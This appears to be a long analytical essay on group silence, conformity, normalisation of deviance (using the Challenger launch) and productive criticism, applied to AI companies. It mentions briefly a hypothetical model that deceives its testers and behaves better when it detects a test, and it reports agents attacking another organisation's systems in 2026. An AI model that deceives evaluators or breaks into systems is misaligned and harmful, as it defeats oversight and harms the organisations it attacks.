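AI researchers have moved together toward language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found that five leading conferences together published fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword through 2022, and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's total. They make no claim about the cause. A cascade could produce a jump like this, but so could a discovery that worked, and language models began to do impressive new things in those years. Thousands of researchers could try the models for themselves, which gave them evidence that did not depend on each other's opinions.

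It is also unclear how far the field has narrowed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) suggests that deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models, has overshadowed other topics. *Paper Espresso* (2026), however, finds up to 408 new topics a month and a stable measure of diversity, and concludes that research is broadening. Both could be right, because a field can produce hundreds of new topics that are nearly all about the same kind of model.

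Some past episodes in AI research are better candidates for a wrong cascade. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recalls that researchers neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, and that the AI industry once committed fully to expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supply. But the paper also mentions gatekeeping against unpopular work, and people who avoid an idea because gatekeepers will punish them are not in a cascade. It also notes the argument that deep learning revived partly because suitable chips became widely available. If so, some early doubters may have been right about what was practical at the time.

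One could test whether investors are copying one another by having each write down an assessment before learning who else is in the round. If the assessments are lukewarm and the round still fills up, the investors were copying. If the assessments are enthusiastic, the investors really do agree, though they could still be wrong.

### Pluralistic ignorance

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something but think the others believe it. Each person keeps quiet and takes everyone else's silence for belief, even though her own silence hides doubt. In the early 1990s the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students at Princeton how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. On average, students said they were less comfortable than the average student, which cannot be true of a whole student body. Over a term, the men's own attitudes moved towards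 the norm they had wrongly imagined.

In 1974, the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family's version of this silence and named it the "Abilene paradox". A family in Texas is playing dominoes on a hot afternoon when the father-in-law suggests driving 50 miles to Abilene for dinner. Everyone agrees, and the trip is miserable. Afterwards they discover that none of them had wanted to go, including the father-in-law, who suggested it only because he thought the others were bored.

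Something similar can happen when more is at stake. In 2006, staff at a Ugandan business school voted to support a lawsuit against the education ministry and to share its cost. Vincent Bagire later interviewed 68 employees and found that most had never thought a lawsuit was the answer but believed their colleagues strongly supported it. David Zhu and James Westphal found in 2011 that pluralistic ignorance among stock analysts helped keep their reactions to share buybacks favourable. An analyst who doubts that AI spending will pay off but thinks her peers are all convinced could keep quiet for the same reason.

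Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with conformity because people keep quiet in both, but only pluralistic ignorance requires them to be mistaken about what the others think. Harvey offered the Watergate cover-up as a possible case of his paradox. But Herbert Porter, a campaign aide to Nixon, said that he kept quiet because of "the fear of the group pressure that would ensue". He might have stayed silent even if he had known that several colleagues shared his qualms, which would make his case conformity, though it could also have been both.

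A group can detect pluralistic ignorance by anonymously asking members what they think and what they believe most of their colleagues think. If the answers differ widely, publishing them may be enough to fix the problem. But publishing the results can also discourage dissent. If a survey at an AI company showed that most staff really were confident about a launch, the doubters would know they were outnumbered and might say even less.

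### Normalisation of deviance

An anonymous survey would reveal no hidden concerns about a danger that people had sincerely come to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to treat a warning sign as acceptable because nothing bad has yet followed. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

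The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas in. On several earlier flights the gas had damaged the rings. Engineers investigated each time and added heat-resistant putty as a further seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the shuttle kept returning safely, so the fixes seemed to work and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

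The forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was 22°F, far colder than at any earlier launch. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* counts 34 people at three sites who joined a conference call about it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rubber rings would seal too slowly in the cold. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest earlier launch, after which they had found serious damage. NASA managers attacked their reasoning. Gas had also got past a ring on a much warmer flight, so the engineers could not show that cold was the cause. One manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

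Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. The engineers repeated their objections. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch without polling the engineers, and the company sent NASA its approval.

People first explained the decision to launch Challenger in two ways. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* reports that the investigating commission and the press thought managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers. Social scientists blamed groupthink. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* gives two of their reasons, that the objectors were stereotyped because they came from an outside firm, and that NASA was overconfident because it had never lost a crew in flight.

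Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake but that nobody committed misconduct. In her account, the important decisions came years earlier. Each time the O-rings were damaged, engineers and managers found a technical reason to think the joint would still hold, and each approval made the next one easier to justify. By January 1986 the people on the call took some damage for granted, so the engineers had to prove that cold would make it dangerously worse, and they did not have the data. Vaughan also blamed the way information was scattered. AHRQ (2005), a review of the book by an American health agency, highlights her finding that departments kept knowledge to themselves and explained away unwelcome test results.

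Vaughan's account explains more than groupthink does. The theory of groupthink deals with a close group that silences doubt, but the people on the call worked for two organisations at three sites, and the engineers stated their doubts at length. The theory also does little to explain why many of the same engineers had accepted the damage for years. The last evening still matters, because the managers shut out dissent by voting in private, and Thiokol had a customer to please. Vaughan also studied a single case that ended in disaster, so her book cannot show how often organisations are right to accept an anomaly. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 strengthens her argument, since NASA had grown used to foam striking the shuttle at launch before a piece of foam caused that accident.

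The error is easy to make because a run of successes proves less than it seems to. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. OpenAI's iterative deployment resembles NASA's cycle of flying, inspecting and repairing. It works when engineers learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, but it misleads them when they take harmless failures as proof that the system can tolerate failure.

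Normalisation shows up in the records when an event that once stopped work later gets a routine waiver. The people who signed the waivers will defend them sincerely. A group can guard against this by writing down in advance which events will halt the work, and by having an outsider who never approved the earlier exceptions decide whether to resume.

### Self-interest

A person may know that a claim is false, know that colleagues know it too, and have no fear of an awkward meeting, but still keep quiet because they have too much to lose by speaking. An employee of an AI company may risk the value of her shares. Someone who has resigned may need a reference. An academic may need a lab's computing power or early access to its models, and a journalist may need its executives to keep returning calls.

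Self-interest can also produce copying that looks like a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which a manager imitates an earlier manager to protect his reputation for ability. Similarly, an investor looks less foolish losing money on AI along with everyone else than losing it by staying out. An investor with this motive might ignore even public evidence good enough to break a real cascade.

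If a financial interest keeps people quiet, they should speak more freely once it ends. Anthropic's staggered limits on when staff may sell their shares offer a natural test. If staff criticized the company publicly more often soon after each limit loosened, that would suggest that money had held them back. This evidence would not be conclusive, because people who sell may already have been planning to leave, and a former employee can have a new interest in attacking the company, such as a job with a rival.

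### Telling the routes apart

These causes can operate together, as they may have on the night before the Challenger launch, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. A respected insider who dissents in public can help people who were merely conforming to speak up. FORRT's *Conformity* notes of Asch's work that even one ally can be enough to weaken the majority's pressure. But if that insider speaks first, others may copy him and start a cascade. The table includes groupthink for comparison. The table's remedies follow from the mechanisms above, and most have less evidence behind them than the mechanisms do.

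| Route | What members privately think | Sign that sets it apart | Remedy that fits | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | They have talked themselves into the plan | The leader's preference came first, and the group considered no serious alternative | The leader holds back an opinion while the group compares options | Asking members whether they have doubts |
| Conformity | They doubt the plan and know the others back it | Answers change when people give them in private | Secret ballots; one visible ally | Larger rewards for accuracy when the question is hard |
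| Information cascade | They have contrary evidence but trust earlier choices more | People cite who else has joined; modest news reverses the trend | Members record and share their own evidence before seeing others' choices | Asking the leading expert to speak first |
| Pluralistic ignorance | They doubt the plan and wrongly think the others believe in it | Anonymous surveys show a gap between members' own views and the views they ascribe to others | Publishing the survey | Taking silence at a meeting as consent |
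| Normalisation of deviance | They sincerely think the risk is acceptable | Records show that a former alarm has become a routine exception | Stopping rules written in advance; outside review | Anonymous surveys |
| Self-interest | They know the problem and have counted the cost of raising it | People speak up after they leave or sell their shares | Legal protection; independent funding and access | Appeals to speak up; a devil's advocate, meaning someone assigned to argue against the plan |

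## What makes criticism productive

Several remedies for silence, such as a visible ally or an outside reviewer, work only if someone then says something useful. Much criticism is useless because the critic is vague, complains to people who can't act on it, or attacks a version of the technology that exists mainly in advertisements. Both parts of the definition of productive criticism, that someone can check it and that the people responsible must answer it, draw on older work about how scientists correct one another.

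### Norms for criticism in science

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton called organised scepticism one of the unwritten rules of science. Under this rule, scientists suspend judgement and examine beliefs using evidence and logic, including beliefs that churches, governments and businesses would prefer they didn't question. Merton described this as both a method for individuals and a duty of the institution. A lone sceptic can tire or be outvoted, but where scepticism is organised, checking is part of everyone's job, and anyone who makes a false claim faces colleagues who know enough to catch it.

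Merton thought this protection weakened when experts dealt mainly with the public, who often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. AI companies are often in that position. They announce results to customers and investors at the same time as to other researchers, and rivals cannot always check the results because the companies keep the models and much of the test data private. Merton was also too hopeful about science itself. He wrote of the "virtual absence of fraud", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) points out that scientists repeat only some experiments and take the rest on trust. The journal that published Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism took 12 years to retract it in full.

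The philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, asks what a community needs if criticism is to have any effect. She starts from the point that data alone do not settle which theory is right. Researchers connect the two through background assumptions, which they rarely state and may not know they hold. Other people have to bring these assumptions into the open, and people who do not share them are better placed to do it. Longino proposes four conditions:

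- The community has recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- There is uptake, meaning that members respond to criticism and that what they believe shifts over time as a result.
- Critics and the people they criticise can appeal to the same public standards, including aims, methods and ethical rules, and can criticise those standards too.
- Members have "tempered equality of intellectual authority". Anyone may have something to contribute, though people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or answer it.

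A community can provide a venue for criticism without letting the criticism change anything. Raman and colleagues describe a data science assignment in which students removed unusual patients from medical records before modelling insurance risk. In answering a discussion question about the removed patients, students recognised that the model might work worse for such people. They then had to continue with the reduced data, and an automatic grader marked the result, so their objection could not change the procedure.

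Uptake is the hardest condition to define. Longino describes it as "response and change". Requiring every criticism to change something would be too strict, because a community that rejects a bad objection for good reasons has done nothing wrong. Lee and Schunn, in a paper on social bias, count answering with new data, reasons and arguments as uptake, as well as revising beliefs. On this reading, a company shows uptake if it changes its beliefs or plans, or gives reasons for not doing so. Uptake depends on the people who receive the criticism, so if a critic does everything right and gets no reply, the recipients are at fault.

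Unequal authority can remove criticism before anyone hears it. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) discusses the people who label online posts as toxic or harmless so that developers can train filters. Developers often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. If most labellers mistake African American English for abuse, the vote discards the labels of the few who understand it, and the filter repeats the majority's error. If developers publish only the final labels, users can't tell that anyone disagreed.

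Longino's conditions do not guarantee that a community gets things right. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that what Longino calls objectivity amounts to agreement about a community's own standards. Longino had already partly conceded this, accepting that an assumption every member shares escapes criticism however good the procedures are. Members may even trust it more because it has survived them. Longino's answer is to seek critics from other communities, and frontier labs probably need them. Enthusiasts and safety researchers in a lab may argue fiercely while agreeing that somebody will soon build very powerful AI, and a person who rejected that idea would be unlikely to apply for a job there. Asking that criticism be checkable also partly answers Freedman's objection, since a test can contradict a belief that everyone shares.

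By this definition, criticism can be productive even if the critic is impolite, wrong or has no better plan. An engineer who discovers that test questions leaked into a model's training data has helped her colleagues even if she doesn't know how to write better questions. Nieman Reports' *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents* lists criticism without alternatives among the traps of writing about technology, which is a fair complaint about an essay but not about a finding like hers.

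### Contrarians, personal attacks and criti-hype

A contrarian opposes a view because other people hold it. He may still be right, so the quickest way to deal with his claim is to check it. A productive critic can say what result would change her mind, and if that result arrives, she changes it or explains why not, while a contrarian moves to a new objection without mentioning the old one. Journalism encourages contrarianism, because a surprising opinion attracts readers whether or not it is correct.

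Personal attacks shift attention from a claim to the person who made it. Jensen Huang's remark about the "ulterior reasons" of executives who warn of catastrophe is an example. But facts about a person can be relevant. If a company asks the public to rely on a new promise, its chief executive's record of keeping promises matters, and anyone can check that record. A personal attack is a mistake when the critic offers it as a reason to reject a claim that others could test for themselves.

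Sincere criticism can also be too vague to answer. The Tow Center's *Strategies for Constructive Technology Criticism* quotes Karen Levy on the outrage over a college that required students to use fitness trackers. Many of the critics ignored the details of the scheme. Levy thinks such criticism "often stands in for more generalized complaints about the state of the world". People who dislike corporate power or constant measurement may have good reasons, but the staff running a fitness scheme can't do much about either.

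Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls another kind of failure "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts promoters' claims and disagrees only about whether the results will be good. If a company says its system will soon replace most lawyers, an enthusiast might call this wonderful and a critic might call it terrible without either checking whether the system can draft a sound contract. The company gets publicity from both. In the terms used earlier, the critic has criticized the system's risks but not its capabilities. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the word to warnings that AI will wipe out humanity.

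Such a warning is criti-hype if the critic relies only on what companies say their models will do, but not if she has tested the models or found something the company would have preferred to keep quiet. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, people who worry about agents breaking into other organisations' systems have had a real event to cite.

In a 2024 essay summarised in National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complains that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to research the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, and neglect technologies doing damage now. He has a point about where attention goes, but a general rule of studying only present harms would stop critics from raising a problem while it is still easy to fix.

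### Hard cases

Anonymous criticism can be productive, but it works better for facts than for judgements. If the leaders of an AI company receive an unsigned complaint that staff skipped a certain test before a certain launch, they can check the records, and the author's name hardly matters. They can't check a complaint that the company's safety culture has collapsed, and will probably argue about who sent it. *Conviction by Proxy*, a practitioner's essay about running meetings, argues that dissenters make a majority wonder whether it is wrong when they believe their objection and hold up under questioning. An anonymous objection can look to the group like one from a devil's advocate. An intermediary who knows the writer's identity can partly make up for this by carrying questions and answers between the writer and the group.

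A warning can be true and still not meet the definition of productive criticism. An engineer might have a strong feeling that the next model will deceive its testers, and turn out to be right. But if she could not point to a test, document or pattern of behaviour, her colleagues could not tell her warning from the many such feelings that turn out to be wrong. Her worry would still give them some information, because, as Fazelpour and Fleisher note, disagreement from a well-informed person is itself a reason to be less confident. How much less depends on how often her earlier worries proved justified. She could help more by saying what she would expect to see if she were right, for example that the model behaves better when it has clues that it is being tested.

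Other warnings need only more time to be checked. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger made a specific claim about cold to the people responsible, but did not have the data that night. Weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated the problem at a public hearing with a piece of O-ring rubber, a clamp and a glass of iced water. When a check is that simple and the decision is irreversible, managers should wait for the check. Some warnings, especially about events without precedent, may be impossible to check until it is too late. They are not productive criticism, but people should not ignore them. Since they can't check the warning, those responsible have to weigh the argument and the burden of precautions.

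Criticism can also go out of date. Suppose a sceptic showed in 2023 that a leading language model failed certain logic puzzles, and published the puzzles. This was productive because it gave developers something to fix. By 2026 newer models solve the puzzles, but he still cites the old result and tells audiences that AI cannot do logic. On Longino's account, he loses equal standing because he has not responded to those who answered his criticism. He could regain it by showing that the new models had seen his puzzles in training, or by publishing new ones that they fail. Promoters make a similar mistake when they quote a record that an audit has since discredited. Giving the model's name and the date with every such claim would prevent much of this.

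A critic may be wrong and still lead a group to re-examine its beliefs. Philosophers differ on how valuable this is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Popper thought the function of criticism was to eliminate false theories, which leaves little use for mistaken objections. John Stuart Mill thought criticism also helped people keep in mind the reasons for their correct beliefs. *Minority Influence Theory* (2010) gives a psychological version of Mill's view, in which dissenters lead people to search for information and consider more options "even when they are wrong".

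A stubborn minority can also keep a neglected idea alive. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between two theories and found that communities can reach the truth more reliably when each scientist hears from only a few others. When everyone hears from everyone, an early run of misleading results can persuade the whole community at once. He suggests this may be why doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which later proved correct. But Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues showed that the effect nearly vanishes with more scientists or a bigger difference between the theories. Experiments are needed to find out whether mistaken dissenters help real groups.

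### Experiments on dissent

Psychologists study how well groups use their members' knowledge with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling what each of them alone knows. Suppose three engineers must choose between two ways of fixing a faulty model, and every advantage counts equally. Fix A has three advantages, which all three engineers know about. Fix B has six, but each engineer knows about a different two. Each engineer therefore knows of three advantages for A and two for B, and all three will vote for A unless they first share what they know and learn that B has more advantages.

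Groups are bad at pooling information that is divided among their members. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose information was divided were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full facts. Groups discussed much more of what everyone already knew than of what only one person knew, a difference of about two standard deviations. Those that brought out more of the divided information made better decisions. Whether they met in person or by computer made no difference.

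In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement improves group decisions. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and split the facts so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when one member already favoured the right candidate. Groups with a single dissenter did as well as groups whose members each favoured a different candidate. Most of the benefit came from more intense discussion, and some from more balanced use of the facts.

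This is good evidence that a mistaken critic can help, but the task made that result more likely because the experimenters had hidden the right answer among the unshared facts, where further discussion could uncover it. Outside the laboratory, the obvious choice is sometimes the best one, and more discussion then takes time without improving the decision.

A manager who wants disagreement may appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared this with authentic dissent, in which the objector really holds the view. Some groups knew that their devil's advocate agreed with the position he had to argue, some knew that he disagreed, and some did not know what he thought. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than all three kinds of devil's advocate. Even an advocate who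 believed his argument did worse than an authentic dissenter, perhaps because people discount an argument that someone has been assigned to make. In an earlier study by the same research group, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

A later experiment had more favorable results for devil's advocacy. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied groups' tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. The researchers formed groups of three from people who agreed or disagreed about how to divide the money, and assigned a devil's advocate to some of them. Groups that both disagreed and had an advocate were less likely to persist with the losing option. An assigned critic may therefore help a group use its real disagreement but be unable to create disagreement in a group that has none.

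An interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, recommends that leaders who cannot find a real dissenter spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about what they wrote. This is more demanding than playing a part for ten minutes, and it would at least give colleagues specific arguments to examine, but this advice has not been tested in the way the devil's advocate has.

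Dissent might help people judge ideas but discourage them from coming up with any, which is why advice on brainstorming has long included a rule against criticism. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested this rule in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004) with 52 groups of five women at Berkeley. Each group had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. Some groups received no further instructions. The others were told to aim for many ideas and speak freely. Of these, some were also told not to criticise one another's ideas, and the rest were told to debate and even criticise them.

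The groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than those without instructions, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. They were only about 0.2 ahead of the groups told not to criticise, and with some 17 groups in each condition, that gap would have had to be around 0.7 to be significant. Members then wrote down further ideas alone. Those who had been told to debate again produced clearly more than those without instructions, but not clearly more than those told to avoid criticism. These later results are less certain than they look, because the researchers treated each member as an independent case even though the four members of each group had just sat through the same conversation.

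A parallel study in France gave similar results. The researchers conclude that debate was generally better than the traditional rule against criticism. A more cautious reading is that allowing criticism did not reduce the number of ideas, which is enough to cast doubt on the rule. The experiment counted ideas but did not show which of them would have reduced traffic.

### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem, a way of getting objections from people who like a plan. The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure. The members then read their reasons out in turn, and the team uses the list to strengthen the plan. Writing alone first makes it harder for members to copy each other. The exercise also lets a member look clever for finding a flaw, which might have seemed disloyal at an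 ordinary meeting.

In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%, and many management guides repeat the figure. He credited it to research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). But their paper, *Back to the Future*, analysed the number and kind of reasons people gave for events. It did not check those reasons against what later happened, so it cannot show that people became better at identifying the right ones. The paper also found that people gave longer explanations with more specific events mainly because they took the outcome as certain, and that placing it in the past or the future mattered much less.

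A longer list of reasons is useful if it includes the one that would have made the plan fail. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) came closer to testing the pre-mortem itself by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the study couldn't check this because nobody put the plan into effect. For an AI launch, a pre-mortem takes an hour or so and seems worth trying, but there is no good basis for claiming that it improves foresight by 30%.

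### Conflict and safety in working teams

Disagreement looks less helpful in surveys of working teams than in laboratory studies. Researchers distinguish task conflict (disagreement about the work) from relationship conflict (friction between people) and process conflict (disagreement about who does what). De Dreu and Weingart pooled the early studies in 2003 and found that teams with more task conflict performed worse (a correlation of −0.23). *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found a correlation of about zero between task conflict and performance (−0.01), while relationship conflict still went with worse performance (−0.16).

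Task conflict had a more favourable relationship with performance than average in top management teams, in studies that measured decision quality or financial results, and where arguments about the work did not come with personal friction. This fits Fazelpour and Fleisher's view that disagreement helps most in complex or uncertain tasks and little in routine ones. A lab's decision about whether to release a model is complex and uncertain, so disagreement should help. But a proposal to delay a launch is also a judgement on colleagues' work and may reduce the value of their shares, so the disagreement can easily turn personal.

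The surveys and experiments also measure different things. In surveys, team members report how much they disagree, but they may be arguing because the team is already failing. Experiments can show that voicing dissent causes better decisions, but their groups, like those in the tests of groupthink, are mostly strangers with little at stake. Employees know who was wrong last time and who decides on promotions, and they may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. The experiments therefore can't show whether people will voice dissent when doing so could harm them.

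Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, approached that problem through psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by asking for feedback and discussing mistakes, and the teams that did this performed better. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from the cohesion that Janis stressed, since members of a team can like one another and still not challenge a bad plan.

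Her study surveyed one company, so it cannot establish that safety caused the learning. Success may also make people feel safe. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. It found that psychological safety was associated with better task performance, even after controlling for good relations with leaders and engagement with the work. That makes it less likely that the measure only reflects job satisfaction, but most of the underlying studies are also surveys.

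The number of problems an organisation reports can be a misleading measure of how well it is run. In an earlier study, from 1996, Edmondson compared drug errors across hospital units, expecting well-led teams to make fewer. The better-led units had higher recorded error rates, which she explained by their nurses being more willing to report mistakes. Similarly, an AI company that publishes many incidents may be careless, or its staff may be unusually free to speak, while a company that reports none may have staff who don't tell managers bad news.

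## The argument that criticism slows innovation

The experiments on dissent mostly tested how well groups choose among options that somebody else had already worked out. An inventor has a different worry. Her option is half-finished, and critics may persuade her or her funders to drop it before anyone learns how good it could become. Freedom to criticise does not seem to reduce the number of ideas people think of in brainstorming experiments, but developing an idea can take decades. People who say that criticism slows innovation usually rely on four premises:

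1. New ideas look weak at first. Early versions have obvious faults and do worse than mature alternatives.
2. Critics judge new ideas by the standards of the old ones, which a new idea may meet only later.
3. Answering critics takes time and money that the inventor could spend on improving the idea.
4. Rivals who ignore their critics therefore get further sooner, and win.

All four claims are sometimes true. Most good ideas look weak at first, but so do most bad ones, so an inventor can't tell from the weakness which kind she has. Answering critics takes time, but a critic who spots a fatal flaw saves time. The claim about rivals relies on famous examples, a weakness it shares with Janis's case studies. People remember founders who ignored the experts and succeeded, and mostly forget those who did so and failed, apart from spectacular cases such as Theranos, whose blood-testing machines did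 not work.

The best-known promotional version of the argument is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and 404 Media quotes him calling it "a form of murder". He also condemned what he called a "mass demoralization campaign" under names such as "tech ethics" and "risk management". Fortune (2023) notes that the essay ends with a list of enemies, including "the know-it-all credentialed expert". Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about the manifesto in a podcast episode, which their firm reposted in January 2026.

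Andreessen's manifesto also praises free inquiry and challenges to the authority of experts. He objects to criticism of technology by people who he thinks do not suffer the consequences of delay. But he asserts the delay without measuring it. He also groups academics who write about ethics with officials who can forbid a product, although academics can stop a company only by persuading someone else to do it.

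### Kuhn's case for dogma

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made a more careful argument for commitment in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963). He claimed that dogmatic commitment is "instrumental in making the sciences the most consistently revolutionary of all human activities" (quoted in Kindi, *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*).

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the theory, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field share. He argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", which extends the paradigm and makes it more precise. They put up with this detailed work because they trust that each puzzle has a solution. The work gives them exact expectations, and only someone with exact expectations can notice that something has gone wrong. Commitment to a theory is therefore how scientists find out where it fails. Every theory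 also conflicts with some observations, so Kuhn thought that a scientist who stops to examine each conflict "will seldom get significant work done".

Newton's theory of gravity shows the benefit and the risk of being patient with a theory that seems to fail. For about 60 years it seemed to give the wrong orbit for the Moon, and some scientists proposed changing the law. In 1750 they found a solution that left the law alone, so patience had been right. In 1859 astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off. They were patient again, and some searched for an unseen planet that would explain it. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's replacement accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. In both cases scientists had good reason to trust Newton and could not have known in advance which anomaly mattered.

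Kuhn came to regret the word "dogma". Schindler reports in *Normal Science* that Kuhn forbade anyone to reprint the essay and would not speak at a 1965 conference in London until the organisers removed the word from the title of his session. Schindler argues that scientists who keep a theory because it solves problems and has no better rival are being reasonable, and that they need not be uncritical to do so.

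Karl Popper replied to Kuhn at the London conference, and his essay "Normal Science and its Dangers" appears in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. Popper agreed that normal science exists but thought it a danger. He pitied the normal scientist as a victim of indoctrination, who accepts a new theory only when almost everybody else is ready to. He also disputed Kuhn's history, pointing out that rival theories of matter had competed since antiquity and that the discussion between them had been fruitful. Yet he conceded that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because people who give in to criticism too easily never learn how strong their theories are.

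Popper and Kuhn disagreed less than they seemed to. Popper wanted a theory's stubborn defenders to work among critics, and Kuhn wanted a community to criticize its basic theory only on special occasions. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, thinks both were wrong to assume that every scientist should behave alike. Some can develop a theory while others attack it, so the question is how many should do each. Rowbottom also finds Kuhn vague about when criticism should begin, because Kuhn does not explain what counts as serious trouble, who decides, or how long to wait.

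Kuhn gives only limited help to people who want to protect new ideas from critics. He defended commitment to the established theory, and he observed that normal scientists are often intolerant of theories that others invent. Applied to AI today, his argument would favour refining language models over backing an outsider who wants to replace them. His argument also doesn't require critics to be quiet. An inventor can persist with an idea while others publish objections to it, as long as she keeps her funding.

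### Reviewers and novel proposals

Critics have the most power over new ideas in funding decisions. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment conducted in the first stage of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease to each of 142 evaluators. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or what other evaluators thought.

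In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, the most novel proposals got lower scores, though scores rose with novelty among the more conventional ones. Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, with a difference of about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the nearest and most distant specialists. The researchers suggest that specialists see more in a proposal than others do, and that most of the extra things they see are faults.

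Random assignment makes the result about expertise fairly secure. The result about novelty is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that highly novel proposals may really have worse prospects on average. Even if they do, a funder could go wrong by following the scores. Suppose an unusual project has a one in ten chance of producing something worth 30 ordinary results. A reviewer who predicts failure will be right nine times in ten, but the project is still a better bet than an ordinary one.

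This is good evidence for the premise that critics mark down unfamiliar ideas, at least when the critics are grant reviewers. The applicants had no chance to answer, and in American science a low score often ends a project. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, supports fewer than one in six applications, and researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. A hostile essay does not have this effect unless funders act on it. The experiment also gives funders a reason to keep specialist reviewers, whose rankings seemed more meaningful than those of larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals.

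### The neural-network story

People in AI who distrust critics often point to the history of neural networks, the family of programs that includes today's language models. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The US Navy funded the work, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

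In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple perceptrons cannot do. One limit is easy to check by hand. A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it should answer "yes" only when exactly one input is 1.

- When both inputs are 0 the total is 0, and the answer must be "no", so the threshold cannot be below 0.
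- When only one input is 1 the answer must be "yes", so each weight must be above the threshold.
- When both inputs are 1 the answer must be "no", so the two weights together cannot be above the threshold.

If each weight is above a threshold that is at least 0, their sum must be above it too. The requirements contradict one another, so no setting of the weights works. A network with a middle layer can solve the problem easily, but in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training the middle layers.

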